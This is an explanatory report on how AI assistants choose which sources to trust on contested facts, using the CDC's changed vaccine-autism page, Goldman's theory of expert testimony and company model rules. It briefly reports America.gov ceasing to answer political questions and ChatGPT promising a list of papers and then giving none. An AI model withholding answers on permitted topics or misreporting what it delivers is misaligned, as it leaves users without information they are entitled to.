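# Which Sources an AI Assistant Should Defer To on Contested Facts

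## What it means for an assistant to defer on a contested fact

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in their own words, drawing on their training text and, increasingly, on pages they look up while answering. One in four Americans uses AI for health information, according to West Health-Gallup figures reported in George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026). The sources behind an answer often conflict, but the assistant still has to respond.

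Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism, and the assistant runs a search. The results include *Autism and Vaccines*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency of the United States, and *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025), from KFF, a health policy research organisation. The CDC calls "vaccines do not cause autism" a claim without an evidence base, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". KFF calls the CDC's new language false and writes that the scientific consensus for decades has been that vaccines do not cause autism.

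When asked whether vaccines cause autism, an assistant that answers "no" defers to researchers over the CDC, and one that answers "nobody knows yet" defers to the CDC over researchers. An assistant that answers "ask your doctor" defers to the doctor. Listing opposing views also requires judgments about sources. Improve the News' *CDC Updates Website on Vaccine-Autism Claims* presents two opposed accounts of the CDC's change side by side. One describes more than 100 studies suggesting a possible link that health authorities ignored. The other, labeled "Pro-establishment narrative", describes two decades of research that found no link. Somebody had to decide that both accounts belonged on the page, that they deserved the same standing, and that "pro-establishment" was a fair name for one of them.

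The usual advice to users has the same problem. Consumer Reports suggests telling the chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals, and then following the links. That works when the three agree, but on vaccines and autism, the government website and the medical institutions now contradict each other.

To defer is to accept a claim because of who makes it, without checking the evidence. Applied to an assistant, the word assumes nothing about how the model works inside and means only that the source's name changed the answer. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tests something close to this. A model first rates a statement, such as "genetically modified organisms damage human DNA", on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers then show the model its own rating beside a conflicting claim, which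 they attribute to an authority such as the World Health Organization, and ask for a new rating. A model that shifts towards the WHO's claim without being shown any data has deferred.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, starts from the old point that no one has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. Even an assistant that goes past the CDC's page to the scientific reviews behind it relies on the committees that wrote them, and those committees relied on researchers to report their data honestly. An assistant therefore has to decide whom to rely on, how far back to check the evidence, and how much of this to tell the user.

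### Three kinds of contested fact

In this report, a contested fact is a question that has a true answer but is publicly disputed among people or institutions that users might trust. The report doesn't cover disputes about values, such as whether the state should require vaccination. Contested facts come in three kinds, which call for different treatment.

Experts are divided when people with the relevant training disagree among themselves, usually because the evidence is thin or points several ways. *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) argues that there is only thin evidence on most of what people ask AI about health, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep, whether to cut out seed oils, and whether to take a probiotic after antibiotics. McNeil, who founded a fact-checking company, also complains that AI almost never answers "we don't know". Thin evidence doesn't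 always mean divided experts, since few specialists may have studied some of these questions closely enough to disagree. But an assistant faces much the same problem in both cases, because there is no settled view to defer to, and taking one body's word means taking a side.

In a *disputed consensus*, experts largely agree but the public or politicians do not accept their view. Expert consensus means broad agreement among people with relevant expertise, not the official position of any one institution. In polling from April 2025, KFF found that 63% of US adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Most people were uncertain about the claim. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that the president had publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism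 while his health secretary's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link. A public dispute this large is easy to mistake for a scientific one. Marchal and colleagues count the ability to distinguish a real debate from a firm consensus with a vocal fringe among the basic competences an AI system should have.

An *official departure* occurs when a body whose job is to report the evidence takes a position that departs from it. The CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. The older text said "No links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD" (autism spectrum disorder), as quoted in CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause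 Autism", now with an asterisk, but the text below it withdraws that statement.

The CDC cites real reviews on that page. For the MMR vaccine, it concedes that reviews by the Institute of Medicine and by a federal research agency found no association with autism, with a high strength of evidence, but it discounts them because the studies were observational. For the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, reviewers in 2012, 2014 and 2021 judged the evidence insufficient to accept or reject a link. A careful answer can mention this real gap in the evidence. But a study can only show that an effect, if there is one, is smaller than some size, so very few statements about health could meet a standard that requires ruling out any effect. Failing to rule out a link is also no evidence that one exists. On MMR, at least, the agency has departed from the reviews it cites.

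The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, would reject this description. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". An assistant therefore has to judge sources even to decide which kind of dispute it is facing. Trusting the official body serves users tolerably well when the public disputes a consensus, but fails them when the official body has departed from that consensus. Giving both sides equal room suits a dispute among experts, but makes a settled question look open.

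### Where an assistant comes to favour some sources

An assistant can come to favour one source over another at four points, and only the last of them is in plain view.

An assistant's deference begins with its training data. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, and the model stores much of that information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can learn the CDC's wording from the many pages that repeat it without anyone deciding that the agency deserves belief. The stored information can also become outdated. A model whose training text ends before November 2025 will have learned the CDC's old sentence, but with a search tool it will find the new one.

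Developers then train the model further on judgements about which answers are better. Some of these judgements come from people who compare answers. A rater who prefers an answer because it names a famous hospital rewards the model for naming it, whether or not the rater looked anything up. Other judgements come from documents in which a company writes down how its models should behave. In one such document, the October version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its assistant to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources", but leaves it to the model and the rest of the training to determine which sources are reliable.

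Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to use while it answers a question. Typically the software turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the software copies passages from some of them into the text that the model reads before it writes. A page that ranks too low to be fetched has no influence at this stage, however good it is. Ranking can also favour the wrong pages. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. All three conditions have links to stem cell treatment, so clinics that sell it have a reason to publish about them.

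Sometimes the designer decides in advance which sources an assistant can use. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, notes that its health answers cite agencies that the health secretary runs. Under that rule, the chatbot can use the CDC's new page to answer the parent's question, but not the American Academy of Pediatrics.

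The pool of sources affects a model's confidence as well as its answer. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) had several language models check claims against PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), Google and Wikipedia, and measured the probability each model gave to its own verdict. Confidence was highest when all three sources agreed, lower when two did, and lowest when none did. An assistant that consults only one of the three won't detect disagreement among them, so it has no reason to sound less certain.

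Finally, the assistant has to word its answer, which can involve three things that readers tend to confuse. Attribution is saying in the answer's text who holds a claim, as in "the CDC states that studies have not ruled out a link". A citation is a link or reference that lets the reader check a claim. Endorsement is the assistant saying or implying, in its own voice, that a claim is true. "Vaccines do not cause autism", followed by a small numbered link, is an endorsement with a citation and no attribution. Many answers have that form, which hides how much of the claim depends on trusting a source.

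An assistant's wording on a contested claim can vary considerably even when the evidence hasn't changed. KFF followed several chatbots from 2023 on. At first, ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only on COVID and vaccine questions, and otherwise pointed people to trusted sources without naming any. By 2024, KFF found, it called more of the tested claims false but still described two statements about firearms as "complex" or "not entirely accurate". Those systems are long out of date, but the choice between "false" and "complex" still arises for every later model.

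It is hard to tell from the outside which of these points determined an answer. Marchal and colleagues describe the way models weigh and summarise conflicting retrieved sources as "largely opaque". Researchers can still test for source preference, a model's tendency to favour information because of the source named when the content is the same. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies this tendency.

### Credibility and reliability

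Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a source to be. The two components come from *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), by the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley. A source is expert if it is in a position to know the truth and trustworthy if it is likely to tell it. The audience can be wrong about either. Reliability is how often a source is actually right on questions of the kind at hand, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

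People can question a source's trustworthiness without questioning its expertise, as the reaction to the CDC's change shows. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist quoted by CIDRAP, complained that the agency was "being weaponized" to promote the health secretary's views, not that it lacked epidemiologists. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN, 2025) urged its community to rely instead on the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and a few other named bodies. It asked people to defer to different sources, and did not ask them to read the studies for themselves.

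The main danger for an assistant is mistaking a source's credibility for reliability. A model learns from text that people wrote, which contains more information about reputation than about reliability. Reputation is often a decent guide, since institutions that are usually right tend to become known for it, but it lags behind changes in reliability. People have written about the CDC as an authority for decades, and that text does not change when the agency rewrites a page. Reliability also varies by topic within an institution, so a single level of trust for the whole CDC would be too high for its autism page and quite possibly too low for much of the rest.

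### Three positions, and the facts they turn on

There are three main views of what an assistant should do when a fact is contested. The first is that it should defer to institutions and expert consensus, because they are right more often than a chatbot or its user would be alone. The second is that it should report who says what and let the user choose. The third is that it should weigh the evidence itself and state a conclusion, with as much confidence as the evidence allows.

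The companies' own documents lean different ways, though neither fits one approach completely. In the 2025 text, OpenAI asked for a fair account of significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", with attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidential support. This is reporting, but someone still has to judge how widely accepted and well supported each view is. OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Anthropic comes closer to the verdict view in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it wants its model's confidence to follow the evidence and good argument, including when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies".

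Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a user's independence is worth when it leads to a false belief, but much of it is about facts that researchers can measure. Reporting who says what helps users only if a source's name changes what they believe, which Hovland and Walter Weiss tested in 1951 by giving readers the same articles attributed to different sources. The benefit lasts only if the effect continues after users forget where they read the claim. The verdict view needs models that judge sources well, and so does the deferential view, because a model has to recognise the experts before it can follow them. All three views rely on citations as a safeguard, but citations protect users little if hardly anyone opens the links.

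The assistant's own standing also matters. At a summit on the day America.gov launched, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", as Gounder reported. If many people come to think so, an assistant's endorsement becomes a credibility cue, a sign that people use to judge a claim without examining its content, and the few companies that build assistants gain influence over what many people believe. Anthropic gives this as a reason for restraint, since its model talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

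## The case for deferring to institutions and expert consensus

One reason to defer to experts is that non-experts can rarely judge a technical dispute themselves. A parent who wants to know whether the MMR vaccine causes autism can find the studies online, but judging them requires knowing how the researchers identified children with autism, which other differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated children they corrected for, and whether each study was large enough to detect a small effect. The philosopher Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that very few people can do this for even one medical question.

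Scientists depend on each other even inside their own specialties. Levy points out that one co-author of a paper typically cannot replicate another's work, and that a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. A field's knowledge is spread over thousands of people, so outsiders who want to use it have to go through a body that has gathered it, such as a review panel, a professional society or a public health agency.

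These institutions also correct mistakes in public. In 2010, The Lancet, a medical journal, retracted the 1998 paper behind the MMR vaccine scare, and the British medical regulator struck the paper's lead author off the register. Twelve years is a slow correction, but specialists could all read and criticize the same paper. An assistant gives each user a separate answer that nobody else sees, so if it weighs the evidence badly for one parent, no other researcher will object.

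Deference also makes an assistant harder to exploit. If it follows whichever argument looks best, anyone who argues well can mislead it, including a clinic with a treatment to sell. Deferring to experts reduces this risk, provided the assistant can tell who they are.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide whom to believe when two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth using, and so has to judge the experts instead of the claim. Some hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to, but that doesn't help here, because nobody can believe both experts. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other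 experts, appraisals by "meta-experts", the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Most of the premises in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. But a novice can still watch the debate, and if one expert rebuts every point while the other never manages a reply, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman treats this sign with caution because well-coached witnesses also perform well. Levy goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

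An assistant can fetch and read both sides' papers in seconds. It may also understand the arguments far better than Goldman's novice would, which is the main reason to think it should judge for itself. But it sees only the part of the debate that its search returns, and a bad argument may go unanswered there because no specialist thought it worth a reply.

The agreement of other experts is nearly as easy to look up, but an assistant cannot readily see how they came to agree. Goldman's main argument, set out below, is that the worth of their agreement depends on how they reached it.

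Meta-experts are people or bodies that assess experts, for example by awarding degrees, accreditations and appointments. Goldman regards these credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass the trainees who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials are common in the text that models learn from, but they record past judgements and are little help when the disputed body is one that usually assesses others, as the CDC is.

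A source's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to check who paid for a study, though it doesn't prove that funding biased the findings, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. An assistant can read a paper's funding statement and look up who appoints the head of an agency. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect from outside, and Goldman thinks it matters more because it also undermines the evidence from agreement and credentials.

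Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person today cannot check a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day can. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown expertise, and can then vouch for the people they train. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record. An AI assistant can look up a source's record while answering a question, so this is where it could improve most on the human novice. Unfortunately, health bodies don't usually publish scored lists of their past claims, and ordinary people will never be able to check whether vaccines cause autism by direct observation, as they can with an eclipse.

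An assistant can easily find a source's arguments and credentials, but it can only partly tell whether others agree with the source and what interests the source has, and it can only occasionally check the source's track record. Arguments and credentials are also what a bad source can most easily imitate.

### Why agreement counts only with independence

Suppose an assistant is 50% confident in a claim, and an expert endorses it. On questions of this kind, the expert is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

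Now a second expert, Y, endorses the claim as well. The assistant has to multiply by a second ratio:

P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is true) / P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is false)

If Y is as accurate as X and errs for unrelated reasons, this ratio is also 4. The odds become 16:1, a probability of about 94%. If Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong. The ratio is then 1, so the probability stays at 80% no matter how many blind followers agree.

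Goldman proves that the ratio can still be 1 when Y follows X only some of the time. The probability that Y follows X could be 0.8 or 0.4, as long as it is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Many real experts fall somewhere between this and full independence. If Y copies X half the time and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy, Y agrees with X 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, for a ratio of 1.5. The odds that the claim is true are then 6:1, a probability of about 86%.

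A minority can even outweigh a majority. If three independent experts support a claim, and one expert with nine blind followers rejects it, the odds are 64:4 in favour, a probability of 94%, although ten of the thirteen people are against. Goldman, for example, would not conclude that novices should believe scientific creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary scientists.

Y can be independent in this sense without working in isolation. Y might run a separate experiment, or might listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. Either way, Y has a chance of rejecting a claim that X wrongly accepts. An assistant comparing two institutions can test for independence by asking whether one of them would have noticed if the other had made a mistake.

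In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion wholly dependent on another adds nothing to it. He holds that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. A follower's opinion can carry information, because the follower may have chosen whom to follow. If two equally good experts disagree, and Y cannot judge the dispute but picks the right expert to copy 70% of the time, Y's support for one side raises its probability from 50% to 70%, even though Y has contributed no thought to the question itself. Goldman's arithmetic still holds, because it applies to followers who are just as likely to copy an expert who is wrong as one who is right, and Y is not such a follower. But it would be a mistake to dismiss a hospital's vaccine advice merely because the hospital adopted it from a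 medical society, if the hospital had looked at the alternatives.

Coady does think the principle points towards something true, and he uses economists' work on information cascades to show it. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why. If the first two choose the same answer, the third has good reason to join them even when her own evidence points the other way, and so does everyone after her. If each person's private evidence is right 80% of the time, fifty people can all agree just because the first two did. Their shared answer is then 94% likely to be right, rather than nearly certain, even though nobody behaved foolishly. Coady ends with a qualified defence of going by how many people hold a view.

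How much to qualify the case for deferring to expert consensus depends on what novices may assume when they don't know which experts influenced which others. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Alvin Goldman that people could treat experts' opinions as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He did allow that numbers might be decisive when almost all the experts agree.

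Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem. Climate change dissenters often admit that most experts disagree with them, but say that the consensus is groupthink. To answer them, a novice has to know whether the experts in that field rely on one another too much. Some reliance is healthy, and the right amount differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics, so only someone with real expertise can tell. In Levy's view, Goldman's tests let people extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones, but can't help anyone who starts by trusting the wrong ones. He would rather work on getting people to trust the right sources in the first place.

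This is a serious objection to the idea of a neutral procedure for assistants. If an assistant runs Goldman's tests, its conclusions will depend on whom it trusted to begin with, which its developers largely determine through training. The objection has less force if the assistant knows the field well enough to see, for instance, that two reassuring studies used the same patient records. But an assistant with that much expertise is no longer much of a novice, so the case for deference is weaker.

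### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, an assistant could defer to both the agency and the expert consensus. The old page stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The CDC withdrew that statement on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a link. CIDRAP reported that the agency also removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website and added an accusation that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

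The health department said it changed the text to follow the evidence. But the page discusses how to interpret the existing studies and what they would have to show before anyone could say "no", without reporting that researchers have found a link.

Scientists objected at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told CIDRAP that the conclusion was "clear and unambiguous" and that there was no link between vaccines and autism. Alison Singer, head of the Autism Science Foundation, said researchers had studied vaccines more thoroughly than any other possible environmental cause of autism. Sam Brandsen, an autistic researcher with an autistic son, didn't know what further proof would satisfy the agency. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, celebrated the change as "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime".

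The scientists' view rests on an unusually large body of evidence. CIDRAP counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, by independent researchers in seven countries, covering 5.6 million people. In Goldman's terms, the number of countries matters more than the number of studies. A faulty database in Denmark, say, or political pressure in Washington could distort one country's results but would be unlikely to produce the same answer in all the others. The studies could still share a weakness, since observational research can repeatedly miss the same hidden difference between groups.

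The rules "follow the official body" and "follow the consensus" now give the parent different answers, so anyone who defends deference in general has to say which one they mean.

Most of the reasons for deference support following the consensus. Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, told CIDRAP that the agency's scientists had no part in the change to its page on vaccines and autism. She had resigned three months earlier, so she did not see the change being made, and the department maintains that it rests on evidence. But if she is right, and the page would now carry Health Secretary Kennedy's view whether or not vaccines cause autism, the CDC would be a non-discriminating reflector of Kennedy on this subject. For an assistant that had already taken his opinion into account, the page would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so add no further evidence.

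The agency's long track record doesn't help much either. CDC scientists built that record by reviewing evidence, so it is a reason to trust what the same process produces. If somebody else wrote the new text by some other process, the record gives little reason to trust it, even though it appears under the CDC's name.

Accountability also failed, or at least worked badly. At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy promised Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose approval he needed, that he would not remove the CDC's statements that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC kept that statement as a heading but replaced the text supporting it. Cassidy protested that any statement to the contrary was wrong and made Americans sicker, but the new text stayed up.

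### Official sources only

America.gov, the White House's chatbot, is designed around the "follow the official body" rule. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, with Google as technology partner, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). It answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and should handle forms and renewals from 2027.

The rule is a good one for most of those questions. The government decides what a permit costs, so its own page is the best source on the price. But an agency can only report what researchers have found about whether a vaccine causes autism, and it can report that wrongly.

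Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects for CBS News. It answered some correctly and others incorrectly, roughly as one would expect if its official sources are sound on many subjects and unsound on a few, although a model can also make mistakes of its own. Having 29,000 sources protects against error less than it may seem to, because Kennedy runs the agencies behind the health answers, and if one office sets the position of several agencies, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single agency's view. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that officials who tell Americans to defer to experts would "never ever again" be able to dominate them. But people who rely on a chatbot restricted to official sources are still deferring, to officials instead of experts.

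The US government's AI chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, which official records show he lost (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). Within two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, although it still debunked some of his other claims. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) described a stage when some users got answers about the election and others got refusals. The change prompted speculation that the administration had interfered. Whatever the cause, no new evidence about the election had appeared in those two days. Whoever runs an assistant can control what it declines to discuss as well as which sources it reads.

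Two weeks later, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania tested ChatGPT to find out what a hesitant parent would hear about the measles vaccine. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases by early October, the most of any state. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, cited the CDC for the two-dose schedule, and gave the effectiveness of two doses as 97%. ChatGPT also said that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism.

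ChatGPT relied on the CDC for the schedule but departed from the CDC's new position on autism in the same set of answers. This is what a defender of expert consensus would want. Trust in an agency ought to vary by topic, though several of the experts who told CIDRAP that the CDC was no longer trustworthy didn't limit their distrust to particular topics. The test doesn't show why ChatGPT answered as it did. ChatGPT may have weighed the sources, or it may have repeated what it learned before the page changed. The test also doesn't show which chatbot is more accurate, because it was informal and used different questions from Gounder's.

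The test exposed one drawback of deference. The testers asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine. ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real adverse effects from papers that later work had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it listed no papers. Such papers exist, and in another answer ChatGPT mentioned fever, mild rash and, more rarely, febrile seizures as possible effects. The missing list will not reassure a parent who already suspects a cover-up.

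### Several independent bodies, and a warning sign

The CDC case is a counterexample to the simple rule of trusting the official body. It is consistent with a better rule, which is to defer to a consensus that several independent bodies share and to treat a body's change of position without new evidence as a warning.

An assistant should check whether institutions that agree are independent of one another. Two agencies under the same minister may amount to one source. A medical society funded by its members, a foreign health agency and a university review panel have different funders and different people to please, so their agreement is strong support for a claim if they have also examined the evidence themselves. American doctors are already reconsidering which institutions to rely on. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that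 many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some are producing their own information. An assistant that finds a hundred leaflets of this kind should ask how many are based on a direct review of the studies, because leaflets that all copy one society's advice add very little to it.

The warning sign is useful because an agency that changes its mind for scientific reasons can usually point to a new trial, a larger dataset or an error in an old analysis. Other bodies can then examine the same material and change their positions too, but in this case they did not. Nine months after the CDC's change, the health secretary's own research had still produced no evidence of a link, as Seitz and Armour reported, while the administration was already carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines.

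After a warning, the assistant should consult other bodies before repeating an agency's new position, which may still be correct. The agency may be right to reread old studies, and some official statements were too confident to begin with. Old training text is usually a handicap, but it helps here because a model that learned the CDC's earlier sentence can notice that the page now reads differently.

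Following the rule takes some discipline, which current models may lack. They tend to favour government sources, which makes the rule harder to follow, and asking a second model is a weak check because different models make many of the same errors. Levy's objection also remains, since somebody has to decide which bodies go on the list. And the rule doesn't help with magnesium and sleep, or with any other question where no consensus exists.

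An assistant that defers to consensus will also sometimes be slow to update. When one agency is the first to notice a real hazard, an assistant that waits for others to confirm the finding will keep giving the old answer until they do. It can limit the damage by telling the user that the agency has changed its position and what reason it gave.

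## The case for reporting who says what and letting the user choose

When an assistant tells a parent that the CDC has changed its page on autism and gives the agency's stated reason, it reports a dispute without settling it. Supporters of the second position want assistants to handle all contested facts this way and leave the conclusion to the user.

Supporters mainly argue that an assistant's maker has no right to settle a public dispute, because none of the roughly one billion people who use a popular assistant chose the company to do so. If the company picks the wrong side, its assistant repeats the mistake to everyone who asks. A parent who hears that the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagree can still reach the right answer, even if the company would have picked the wrong one.

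Supporters also say that people are entitled to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI (2025) calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". This argument is more convincing for values than for facts, since whether a vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But a parent has to decide whether to vaccinate and live with the decision, which is a good reason to tell them what the answer is based on.

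Attribution also makes claims easier to check. "The American Academy of Pediatrics sees no link" is true even if the academy is mistaken, and a reader can confirm it on the academy's website, whereas checking "there is no link" means going through the studies. Attribution can also show that sources aren't independent, for example when three of the bodies in an answer report to the same health secretary.

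Reporting who says what also protects users when the leading authority is wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed an open appeal to health bodies to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO later added it to its guidance. An assistant that deferred to the WHO that July would have repeated the error, while one that reported the dispute would have given users a reason to improve ventilation. This case is easy only in hindsight, because most small groups that contradict the WHO turn out to be wrong.

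Attribution only helps readers who know something about the source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes two new publications covering Alaska's Senate race, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. American Independent Media is behind the first, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind the second. Most readers would learn nothing useful from the words "according to The Alaska Navigator", even when the attribution is correct. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on election questions and found that they almost never mentioned such ties.

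### Rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Wikipedia

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, announcing it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one just from what it thinks they would like to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new and old texts "philosophically and practically similar", so the detailed rule of October 2025 is probably still a good guide to what OpenAI means by objectivity.

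Under that rule, the assistant should describe significant views fairly, particularly those with support from reliable sources, and present the strongest arguments for each. But OpenAI limits this in two ways. On a factual question such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. Where no valid opposing perspective exists, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality" or excessive qualifications. The assistant therefore has to judge whether a valid opposing view exists before deciding whether to report one.

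One of OpenAI's examples is the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The approved answer first covers the benefits: revenue for public services and, in some proponents' view, greater fairness. It then covers the costs, such as lower investment and wealthy people moving their money abroad, and ends by saying that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and a society's idea of fairness.

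The question is partly about values, but the answer also contains contested factual claims, such as how far higher taxes reduce investment. Although the answer is balanced, it doesn't identify who makes these claims. "Opponents suggest" could refer to a finance ministry, a group of economists or a lobbyist, so the user can't check the claim or judge its source.

The rule also lets someone other than the user choose the perspective. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. It doesn't allow outside customisation of ChatGPT to introduce biases or omissions that could stop users forming an informed opinion, but someone using another company's app may mistake one side's case for a neutral report.

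*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its model, compares the model's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people on all sides. By default, the model should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on heated political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, the model should say so plainly, even if some users won't like it. An assistant following this guidance would report both sides of a question that divides experts, but give a direct answer on the MMR vaccine.

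*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic also tests for even-handedness. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Another model then grades whether the two responses show equal depth and willingness. This can detect a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and only a short, reluctant list for the other. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so a model could get full marks even if both essays were equally misleading.

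Wikipedia's editors have worked under a similar rule for more than twenty years. Their policy, *Neutral point of view*, requires articles to give all significant views published in reliable sources "due weight", meaning in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, suggested a rough test in 2003. If most people in the field hold a view, it should be easy to support it from standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. A view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in a general article.

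The editors measure prominence in reliable sources and expressly exclude prominence among the public. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the assistant should give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but the rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The choice makes a large difference for vaccines and autism, because a much larger share of the public than of researchers thinks there may be a link.

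Wikipedia's editors also argue about weight in public. Anyone can read the discussion behind an article, see who changed a sentence and object. The user of an assistant sees only the finished answer. OpenAI does take comments on its general rules. It says it made some changes in September 2025 in response to public input, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it is again asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck. But a parent who thinks a particular answer gave the CDC too much space has no public page for disputing it, as Wikipedia's readers do.

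### The US government as a buyer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of such a dogma.

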